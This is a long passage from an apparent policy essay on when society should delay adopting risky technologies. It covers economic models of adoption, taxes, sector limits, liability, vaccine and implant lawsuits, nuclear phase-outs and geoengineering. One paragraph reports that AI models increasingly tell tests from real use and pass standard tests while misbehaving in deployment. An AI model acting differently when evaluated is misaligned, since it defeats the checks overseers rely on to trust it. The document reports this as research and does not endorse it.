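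In the example, the gain is 2 − 1 = 1. The chance of being trapped is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year, and the bracketed term is 50 + 285.7 = 335.7. The expected social loss is therefore 0.005 × 335.7 ≈ 1.68, which is more than the gain, so society should wait.

The firm's condition is the same except that γ replaces δ. Its bracket is 50 + 104.3 = 154.3 and its expected loss is about 0.77, so it adopts immediately. The firm has the same information and patience as society and differs only in ignoring part of the damage.

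If no disaster came, society would adopt the technology in this sector after about eleven years, when the probability of a disaster had fallen to about 13% and the new technology's lead over the old one had grown slightly. In the model, every sector eventually reaches such a date as long as no disaster occurs. The model therefore supports delaying adoption, but it supports abandoning a technology only after harm has appeared.

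Acemoglu and Lensman make one assumption that may understate how readily firms adopt a risky technology and another that may overstate it. The first is that a firm bears enough of the damage to stop voluntarily after a disaster if it can. A firm that bore none would adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old, and would keep using it after a disaster. The second is that the firm keeps everything its sector produces. If customers took 30% of the yearly gain in our example and the firm's expected loss stayed at 0.77, the firm would gain only 0.70 and would wait, as society should. Capturing less of the gain can therefore offset some of the effect of ignoring harm to others.

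### Why faster progress can be a reason to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman put illustrative numbers into the model to see how long caution might last. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6% or 3.8%, based on forecasts of what AI and other automation could add to American growth. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The starting probability of a disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

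With these numbers, firms also take decades to adopt the new technology. If private damage is the square root of social damage, the rule behind γ = 1.73, the model's formula implies that firms finish adopting after about 31 and 40 years. One reason is that the two technologies start out equally good. At 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, the new one is only 27% better after forty years, so even a reckless firm has little to gain at first. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more and describes the spread as faster than the personal computer's. The 40- and 60-year figures are useful for comparing cases, but they are poor forecasts for AI.

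Surprisingly, a better technology should be adopted later, partly because the damage grows along with quality. If gN in the worked example rises from 2.6% to 3.8%, this year's gain is still 1, but the expected social loss rises from 1.68 to 10.25. The firm's own expected loss rises to 3.9, so it would wait too. Delay also gives up a smaller share of the technology's value when growth is fast, because more of that value lies far in the future. Waiting ten years gives up about 13% of the present value of the slower technology's output, but only 2% of the faster one's.

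When a society fears large, lasting damage from a technology, the technology's large advantage can be a reason to wait. This complicates the Mechanize argument that a large enough advantage makes refusal hopeless. But the model has no rival countries, so it can't show whether a society that waited would fall behind.

The result also depends on how bad the damage is. In the version published the following year, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that the result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. In those sectors, faster growth calls for faster adoption. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large means society should wait longer. They also assume that society cares only about average outcomes, and the economist Charles Jones has shown that risk aversion can change the answer greatly.

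### Taxes and limits by sector

A government could close the gap by charging firms for the damage they ignore. The right yearly tax on using the new technology in a sector is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)QN/(ρ − gN).

In the example, the tax is about 0.91. This raises the firm's expected loss from 0.77 to society's 1.68, so the firm waits as long as society would want. The tax has to apply before any disaster. It would change nothing afterwards, because firms that can switch back already do so without it and the others can't.

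A tax tailored to each sector requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each, so a government may prefer one rate for all. This can fail when the firms that do the most harm bear the least of it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Give platforms a social damage of 4 and a private damage of 1.2, give manufacturers 1.5 and 1.4, and leave the other numbers as before:

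| | Gain | Expected social loss | Firm's expected loss | Tax that makes it wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 1 | 2.39 | 0.39 | At least 0.61 |
| Manufacturers | 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 | At least 0.46 |

Manufacturers should adopt and platforms should wait. But any uniform tax high enough to hold back the platforms also stops the manufacturers, who have less to gain by ignoring the risk. A uniform tax can delay every sector without changing the order in which they adopt, so it works only if the sectors that do more harm also bear more of that harm themselves.

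The alternative is to bar the new technology until a set date from the sectors where it would do the most harm, and allow it in the others. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. In our example, barring sectors with damage above 2 would stop the platforms but not the manufacturers. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some combination of threshold and date is better than no rule, and that adding a uniform tax can improve the result further. A badly chosen threshold or date could make things worse. The government needs to know which sectors are dangerous, but not the exact damage in each. The European Union's proposed AI Act made a similar distinction by placing stricter requirements on "high risk" uses.

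Advance limits can also block uses that would have proved harmless. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Such rules are a serious alternative when a court can trace the harm and the company can stop or pay damages, but they offer little protection against irreversible disasters.

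### Whether society can learn without adopting

Waiting makes sense in this model because society learns about the danger as time passes, even if no one uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that society might learn more from early use, or that early use might add to the risk.

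Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society discovers a technology's harms by adopting it. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. He contrasts this with "lab learning", where testing reveals harm at a fixed rate regardless of adoption.

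Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt if the probability of harm is below one third. The table shows the best level of first-period adoption for probabilities just below and just above one third, assuming a lab detects a harmful technology half the time.

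| Probability of harm | How society learns | If it can stop later | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Not at all | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | By use | 100% | 59% |
| 30% | In the lab | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | By use | 100% | 46% |
| 35% | In the lab | 0% | 0% |

If the technology has a 35% chance of being unsafe, a society that can stop later should adopt it fully, even though it expects to lose 0.05 in the first period. The technology has a 65% chance of proving safe, which would make the second period worth 0.9, and this adds 0.585 to the expected value. With these numbers, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 49%. If society can't stop later, learning by use makes a pessimist bolder and an optimist more cautious, and both should begin with partial adoption. Learning in the lab never gives society a reason to adopt sooner.

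So the case for delay depends on whether tests can find the harms. For AI, Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. In one study they cite, models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well as other models on standard tests. In another, models with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

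This evidence supports Gans on how people discover harm, but it doesn't settle whether they can undo it. Bengio and colleagues also report that fixing an AI system after deployment is difficult because it disrupts the organisations that depend on it. A few models now underlie services in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. The combination of learning by use and harm that is hard to undo points to the middle of Gans's table, where society tries the technology on a limited scale. He adds that spending on limiting harm, such as better cyber-security, can partly replace learning by use, because a society that can contain the damage has less need to discover it early.

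In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, can't reverse its expansion, and is more willing to take risks than society. They prove that the regulator can best protect against the worst case by capping how far the technology may expand by each date and revising the cap as evidence arrives. If a firm expands more slowly than the cap allows because it wants to wait for news, society also benefits, so the regulator has no reason to penalise it. The proof doesn't give the level of the cap, and the paper leaves open who should set it and how to enforce it.

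Waiting can also be dangerous if a risky version of the technology is already in use. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of moving to a stronger AI model from the danger of running the current one. Slowing down doesn't by itself make each move safer, and it prolongs exposure to existing models, so delay helps only if researchers use the time to reduce the danger. In his scenario, they must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57. At the productivity he assumes, this takes about 17 months with all of a company's computing power, and the schedule allows at most 30. The plan therefore fails if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, and nobody has measured how quickly it reduces danger. His starting numbers come from one forecasting group's judgements, so the results are mainly illustrative.

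### Market failures in AI

In the models, companies adopt a risky technology too early only if they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Bengio and colleagues list several reasons to expect this in AI. Harms are often spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to a particular company, which reduces the incentive to prevent them. When someone uses an AI system to create intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't pay for. It is also unclear how well existing liability law can compensate for such harm, because model developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

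Pressure to adopt AI adds to the problem, both for companies considering delaying a release and for governments that see AI as strategically important. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on whether these work over the long term. Governments also lack information they would need to set a tax or a sector limit, because companies disclose little about their training data and internal tests.

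Companies can harm one another too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and thereby reduce the spending they all depend on. Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI. The replaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. Automating the task saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

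Each firm does best by automating heavily, whatever the others do. With these figures and very many firms, they automate at twice the rate that would maximise their combined profits, so owners lose along with workers. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 loss and choose the best rate for the industry, so competition makes the excess worse here. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task equal to the loss the firm ignores, which is $31.50 with ten firms, corrects the excess, while a universal basic income or a tax on profits does not change the incentive to automate. Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their gains in the industry. Relaxing this assumption shrinks the excess but does not remove it. Nobody has yet measured how much demand AI layoffs destroy.

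## How the risks and rewards of one research project decide its fate

An industry's choice about a technology results from many smaller decisions by companies and laboratories about whether to fund a particular project. They weigh what the project may earn against what it will cost, including any harm they expect to have to pay for. If any of these estimates changes, they may run the project differently or drop it.

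### The developer's calculation

Let C be the cost of a project, p the chance that it produces something saleable, and V the income from the product, discounted because it arrives later. Let q be the chance that the product turns out to be harmful, H the harm it then does, and L the part of that harm which the firm pays for. The project's expected value, the sum of its possible outcomes each multiplied by its probability, is

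p(V − qL) − C for the firm,

p(V − qH) − C for society.

This assumes the firm captures the product's whole benefit, so the two values can differ only because of harm.

Take an invented case. A company can spend $100 million on a new food preservative, with a 30% chance of a product worth $600 million. There is a 2% chance that any such product is of a kind that does $20 billion of harm, but the company can lose at most $1 billion. In millions of dollars, the project is worth

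0.3 × (600 − 0.02 × 1,000) − 100 = +74 to the firm,

0.3 × (600 − 0.02 × 20,000) − 100 = −40 to society.

Suppose that a $10 million safety study, run alongside development, would always identify a harmful product before launch. With the study, the project is worth 0.3 × 0.98 × 600 − 110 = $66.4 million to the firm and to society alike. Society gains $106.4 million from the study, but the firm loses $7.6 million, because it pays $10 million for the study and gives up an expected $3.6 million in sales of harmful products to avoid only $6 million in expected damages.

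| Most the firm can lose | Value to firm without the study | Value to firm with the study | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | +$74 million | +$66.4 million | Launches untested |
| $5 billion | +$50 million | +$66.4 million | Runs the study |
| $20 billion | −$40 million | +$66.4 million | Runs the study |

The firm runs the study if its liability is above about $2.3 billion, which includes the case of full liability. If no such study existed, the firm would go ahead with the project unless its liability exceeded $13.3 billion, in which case it would drop it. So liability can change how a firm carries out a project as well as whether it does so, and which of these happens depends largely on whether a cheap test exists.

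A five-year regulatory delay to the launch would also cut the untested project's value to the firm from $74 million to about $8 million, if the firm discounts future money at 10% a year. A sixth year would make the project a loss. A rule that only postpones a product can therefore cause a firm to abandon it, if the firm expects the delay before it spends the money.

### Why the firm pays for only part of the harm

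The main reason is limited liability. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if a company with $1 billion in assets owes more than that in damages, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the remaining losses.

Insurance could close the gap. An insurer covering the full $20 billion would expect to pay out $120 million on the untested project, so it would charge at least that much or insist on the study. But a firm that can avoid paying its largest debts has little reason to buy so much cover unless a law or a customer requires it. Insurers may also refuse to sell it. Major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate liability policies, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

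A scandal can damage a firm's reputation and reduce sales of its other products. If a scandal over the preservative would also cost the company $1.3 billion in those sales, the study would pay for itself. A start-up with a single product has no other sales to protect, so it has less reason to be careful than a large company running the same project.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

A firm can also learn by waiting. The option value of waiting is the gain from being able to decide later with better information. It is largest when a step cannot be undone.

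Suppose the company has already spent its $100 million and has a working but untested preservative. Launching it now is worth $580 million to the company and $200 million to society. Researchers abroad will find out, at no cost to the company, whether the preservative is harmful. Waiting for their answer is worth $588 million to the company and the same to society, less the discount for delay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company gains from waiting only if the answer comes within about seven weeks, while society gains even if it takes as long as eleven years.

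With these figures, the timing of a review also matters. Society should not start the untested project, which is worth −$40 million. But once the money has been spent, society does better by launching the product than by scrapping it. Reviewers who see the project only after development may therefore approve something they would have stopped earlier.

### Medical implants

A wave of lawsuits in the United States offers a test of whether such calculations affect real research. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, each of which contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and 1,605 patients and spouses sued DuPont, which still had money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total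 revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of another such bill would have cancelled out the income.

In a January 1993 letter to customers, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont wrote of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. The company stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also withdrew. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

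In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured how this affected research. They compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw implants and silicone breast implants, which were the subject of similar lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It fell for firms of all sizes, though less for the six largest, and the decline affected both the most cited and the least cited patents.

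Two facts suggest that the shortage of materials was an important cause of the fall. The number of implant operations did not drop relative to other procedures, as it would have if patients' fears were the cause. American firms also cut back more than foreign ones, which faced the same courts when they sold in the United States but could buy materials more easily from suppliers abroad. DuPont's own research on the polymers did not decline, because implants made up a tiny part of the market for them.

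In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting returned to its old level within four or five years but never exceeded it, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. They estimate the loss at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the full benefit of fewer faulty implants.

Liability did little here to separate good projects from bad ones. DuPont could not tell which of its customers made safe implants, so it cut off all of them. The results are different when patients sue the company that designed the device. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During major lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average, defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new products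 in the category under litigation. They did not cut back in other categories, their patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices released during and after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones. Like the preservative maker under higher liability, these firms mostly continued the work with more care.

### Childhood vaccines

Lawsuits also threatened the American supply of childhood vaccines. Between 1980 and 1984, the number of suits against three makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 4 to 73, and the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986 only two companies still made that vaccine, and polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had one maker each, according to Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine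 Industry?*

Vaccine prices give an idea of what the lawsuits cost. Most of the suits blamed the whooping cough component of the combined vaccine for neurological illness. In 1975, a dose cost 76 cents with that component and 74 cents without it. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) estimate in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that liability made up nearly 96% of the combined vaccine's price by 1986.

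In 1986 Congress took most of these claims out of the ordinary courts. Since 1988 a public fund, financed by a tax on each dose, has compensated injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. At first the tax matched the expected cost of injuries, at $4.56 for the combined vaccine and 6 cents for the version without whooping cough. Buyers thus still paid for the average harm, but manufacturers no longer faced a small chance of ruin. The combined vaccine's price before tax fell by 34%, and Philipson and colleagues found no evidence that vaccines became less safe. They argue that where a regulator already enforces a strict safety standard, liability may raise prices without improving safety.

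Kim and colleagues compared vaccines covered by the law with others between 1980 and 1995. They found that the law raised output by about 4 million doses a year for each type of vaccine but had no clear effect on the number of clinical trials. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay for hepatitis B and influenza vaccines, output rose by as much as 20 million doses and companies ran about three more trials a year for each type. These comparisons involve only four types of vaccine on each side, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, they suggest that the prospect of sales did more to encourage new projects than protection from lawsuits.

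Manufacturers also left for reasons other than lawsuits. Their number fell from 26 in 1967 to 17 in 1980, before the worst of the litigation, and to 8 by 1996 despite the new law. These counts appear in Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026), an opinion piece against a Senate bill that would let patients sue vaccine makers directly again. Its main example is a 76% effective Lyme disease vaccine that went on sale in 1998 without the fund's protection. A group of 121 people sued, most over arthritis, and the maker withdrew the vaccine in 2002, although a federal review had found no proof that it was dangerous. Reason blames the lawsuits, while the company cited poor sales. Both may be true, since publicity about the claims could have put off patients.

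### A cap that kept nuclear power going

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but the companies feared that one accident would ruin them. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Insurers together offered only $60 million of coverage.

Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. Operators had to buy the available insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at the combined $560 million. In the worst case, the operators' insurance would have covered less than 1% of the damage, taxpayers about 7%, and the victims the rest. The cap also protected reactor manufacturers and other suppliers, so no supplier faced the risk that later drove DuPont out of implants.

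Companies had an obvious interest in saying that they could not build without the cap, but a court also found that two planned plants in the Carolinas would probably not go ahead without it. The Supreme Court accepted that finding in 1978, when it upheld the law against a challenge from nearby residents. Congress had intended the protection to last ten years but has kept renewing it. Industry contributions have since replaced the public money and raised the available cover to about $16 billion. The cap removed one obstacle to building plants, but high costs later stopped many of them.

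The companies in these cases held back to avoid losses of their own, so none of the cases is a resisted temptation in AI Impacts' sense. They do show that liability can stop work that would benefit many people, and that a government can restart it by limiting that liability. Congress did this for reactors in 1957, for childhood vaccines in 1986 and for implant materials in 1998, each time because it wanted an industry to continue.

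### A fixed fee and a hard limit

Regulators usually know less about a project than the people running it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how fast. As in their later *Technology Speed Limits*, the regulator wants to guard against the worst case, while the developer tolerates risk and can't undo its steps. In this paper, those steps are experiments.

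The regulator's solution is to charge a fixed fee to begin, charge nothing for each experiment, and set a hard limit on how far the experiments may go. It sets the fee at the most the developer would pay if it expected to learn nothing. Any chance of learning makes the project more attractive, so the regulator can rely on collecting the fee. Because experiments below the limit carry no extra charge, the developer responds fully to what it discovers. If the results are bad enough to make this risk-tolerant developer stop, society would want to stop as well.

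The hard limit protects against a firm slowly growing more confident. Suppose a firm will continue while it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that its technology is safe, but society would want at least 90%. The firm starts at 60%, and each experiment without an accident raises its estimate by one percentage point. After ten experiments it is at 70% and still going, although at every step society would have wanted it to stop. A tax on each experiment doesn't reliably prevent this, because the firm may always be just optimistic enough to pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society's worst-case loss then has no bound. The regulator should raise the limit only when its own evidence improves, not because the firm has become more confident.

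### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Guerreiro and colleagues study the release of AI systems whose developers may be sincerely more optimistic than the regulator. Charging a developer for all the harm it caused would lead it to make the right decisions if it could pay and shared the regulator's beliefs, but this result no longer holds when they disagree. If the preservative maker is liable for the full $20 billion but puts the chance of a harmful product at 0.1% instead of 2%, it expects to pay $6 million, the same as when it believed the 2% figure and could lose only $1 billion. It values the untested project at $74 million and the tested one at $69.8 million, so it skips the study again.

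The regulator could instead charge for expected harm before release, using its own estimate. In the model, this charge can determine whether a system goes on general sale, since the regulator can charge nothing for a system it considers beneficial and take all the revenue from one it considers harmful. But the regulator can't use it to ensure that an earlier trial is the right size. Optimistic developers expect a trial to lead to a profitable launch, so at any given charge they run larger trials and expose more people. The correct charge would therefore depend on each developer's beliefs, but a developer reporting its own beliefs would overstate its worries, because pessimists would pay less.

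Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the trial, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the approach works even when limited liability would let the developer escape paying for the worst harm. They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind. If nobody can reverse a release, a trial comes too late to help, and the regulator has to permit or forbid the system on present evidence. They accept that liability works well where courts can make developers pay and developers know much more than regulators do.

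The result depends on valuing every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, which may be wrong. In the preservative example, a compulsory study wastes about $4 million if the developer's estimate of 0.1% is correct, while skipping it costs society $106 million if the regulator's estimate of 2% is correct. The regulator should therefore require the study unless it is more than about 96% sure that the developer is right. This argument would be weaker if the study were slow or expensive.

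An unreliable study would also lower the project's value to society. Federal regulators approved Vitek's jaw joint in 1983, after expert panels had reviewed clinical trials, and its faults appeared only after years of use. If the preservative study caught half of the harmful products instead of all of them, the project's value to society would fall from $66.4 million to $8.2 million. If it caught fewer than about 43%, society would do better to abandon the project.

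## Nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied three possible cases of resisted temptation, in which people who stand to gain from a technology hold back out of concern for others. Nuclear power supplies electricity with little air pollution, but several countries have rejected it. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but nobody has tried it on a large scale. Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, can test a vaccine quickly but are rare.

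AI Impacts gives rough estimates of what society lost in each case:

| Technology | Estimated loss | Who might have gained | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Some countries | Political decisions after local protests and accidents |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries, global organisations | Opposition to experiments from scientists and environmental groups |
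| Challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for covid | Drug companies | Cautious ethics boards |

### Countries that gave up nuclear power

Italy had four reactors when the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. In a referendum the next year, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each of three technical questions, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four reactors. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 called the closures a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, or over €2 billion a year, and began planning new plants. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and 94% of Italian voters then rejected the plan, according to AI Impacts. The €50 billion figure is hard to rely on because it came from a government that wanted to build reactors.

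Germany closed working nuclear plants that their owners wanted to keep running. Its anti-nuclear movement began with a local protest at Wyhl and grew into national organisations, including the Green Party. No company started building a reactor in Germany after 1982. A coalition that included the Greens decided on a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, but after Fukushima it ordered every reactor to close by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023.

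*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. Coal plants replaced much of the lost output, and deaths from their pollution accounted for over 70% of the total. Jarvis and colleagues lowered the estimate to €3–8 billion a year in the published version (2022), still mostly from deaths. They conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile.

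Even €8 billion is only about 0.2% of Germany's annual GDP. The phase-out caused many deaths, but it didn't leave Germany far behind its rivals. This fits Mechanize's reply that countries could refuse nuclear power because they had substitutes.

Power companies also could not have earned most of what was lost, since nobody pays a reactor's owner for cleaner air. But a company that has to close a paid-off reactor does lose cheap power, while one that decides not to build may lose nothing. The investment bank Lazard, whose estimates AI Impacts uses, estimates that electricity costs $29 per megawatt-hour from an existing American reactor and $129–198 from a new one. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

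Germany's phase-out therefore meets the feasibility and value criteria for a resisted temptation fairly well. The motive is less clear, because voters who feared an accident were protecting themselves as well as other people. The owners still qualify, because AI Impacts' definition includes actors who are stopped by other people's concerns. The phase-out is good evidence that a government can end a profitable business, but the owners showed no restraint.

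### Why American reactors became so expensive

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally, and its reactors still supply about a fifth of its electricity. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but the national organisations that followed could not win a ban even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But new plants became too expensive. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Utilities have completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

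Costs also rose in France, but much more gradually. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a large construction programme without public or parliamentary debate, and France now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so American prices reflect more than the necessary cost of a reactor.

AI Impacts and Korzekwa mainly blame regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts is unsure whether the commission had no reason to want new plants or activists used the rules to stop them.

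In the Associated Press's *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright instead attributes Vogtle's delays and overruns to bad planning, supply problems and the covid pandemic. The bad planning may be partly an effect of the earlier halt, because a country that hasn't built reactors for decades has few people who know how to plan one. Cheap natural gas helps to explain why utilities later closed working reactors, but it can't explain why orders collapsed in the 1970s, because it became plentiful only in this century.

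The cause affects how much the United States gave up. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules, nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the saving would be

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year.

It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths and $30 billion of climate damage a year. But coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so this would mean replacing every coal plant. AI Impacts finds that replacing gas instead would save almost nothing directly, and would avoid about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage. The commercial incentive was thus much smaller than the benefit to society, and it shrank as gas replaced coal.

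### Learning by building

In many industries, each doubling of the number of units built lowers the cost of the next one by roughly the same percentage. If the reduction is 10%, plant number n costs

K × n^(−0.152),

where K is the cost of the first. Suppose that the first reactor costs $10 billion and that a reactor can compete with coal once it costs $6 billion. The eighth costs $7.3 billion, and the 29th is the first to cost less than $6 billion. A country that stops after eight will think reactors are uncompetitive. To get to the 29th, companies would have to build another twenty at a combined loss of about $10 billion, and much of the benefit would go to whoever built later.

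Nuclear construction costs in the United States and France fell in the usual way until about 1970, then rose. Korzekwa argues that stricter rules and public opposition after 1970 led to fewer plants and fewer small-scale design experiments, so engineers learned less about building reactors cheaply and safely. But a lack of practice can't have started the rise, because the United States built most of its plants between 1970 and 1990, and French costs rose even as France built dozens. Lack of practice better explains why American costs stayed high.

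Learning by building also makes counterexamples harder to identify, because the test depends on what somebody could have gained from the technology. If early restraint keeps a technology expensive, a later decision not to use it looks like an ordinary choice to save money.

### Reactors for data centres

The American government now hopes to lower costs by building many plants of one design. In June 2026 it announced up to $17.5 billion in loans toward ten large reactors of the type used at Vogtle, largely to meet data centres' demand for electricity. Wright expects that building many reactors will create a supply chain and experienced builders. Officials want all ten under construction by 2030 and supplying power in the mid-2030s, so it will be years before anyone knows whether he is right.

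Companies are also trying to restart three closed plants (Arab News, *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*). Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of power from the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island, and Google is working with the owner of Duane Arnold in Iowa. The third plant, Palisades in Michigan, began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted. No commercial reactor is known to have resumed generating power after decommissioning began.

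These three plants are weak examples of restraint. Their owners closed them largely because their electricity was considered too expensive, and two are due to reopen because technology companies will pay a premium for it. The revival is better evidence that profitability affects these decisions than that concern about accidents has faded.

Money may also be changing how much risk regulators accept. In November 2026, US regulators authorised four small reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. A critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the regulators had postponed important safety questions, according to TechRadar's *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) likewise warns that speeding up nuclear projects for AI raises serious concerns about safety and oversight.

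Italy's refusal may also turn out to be a delay. On 23 September 2026, its Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law authorises no reactors, but gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. Italians still used nuclear power while avoiding reactors at home. Since the 1987 vote, Italy has become one of Europe's largest users of nuclear electricity from neighbouring countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). In a June poll cited in Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power*, 51% supported a restart, but most opposed a plant near their own homes.

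### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as lower output from solar panels might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

The benefit of solar geoengineering is uncertain. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, and doubts that even researching geoengineering is wise. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman 2025) reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. AI Impacts considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming,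 but says countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Solar geoengineering therefore does not clearly pass the feasibility test.

A large country would be the most likely to try solar geoengineering alone. AI Impacts estimates that such a country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, which is 1% or less of the global benefit. It bases this on what large countries spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. A country that received a tenth of even the lowest estimate of the global benefit would gain $100 billion a year, so the temptation could be much stronger by mid-century than it is now. Oil companies might want to use geoengineering to protect their market, but AI Impacts thinks they would gain little after the cost and the public backlash.

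Opponents of solar geoengineering have acted mainly against research. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, but for decades they treated it as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 the prominent atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on using particles to limit warming, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. AI Impacts credits Crutzen with breaking the taboo. Rising concern about climate change may also have contributed, but few scientists could have made the subject respectable.

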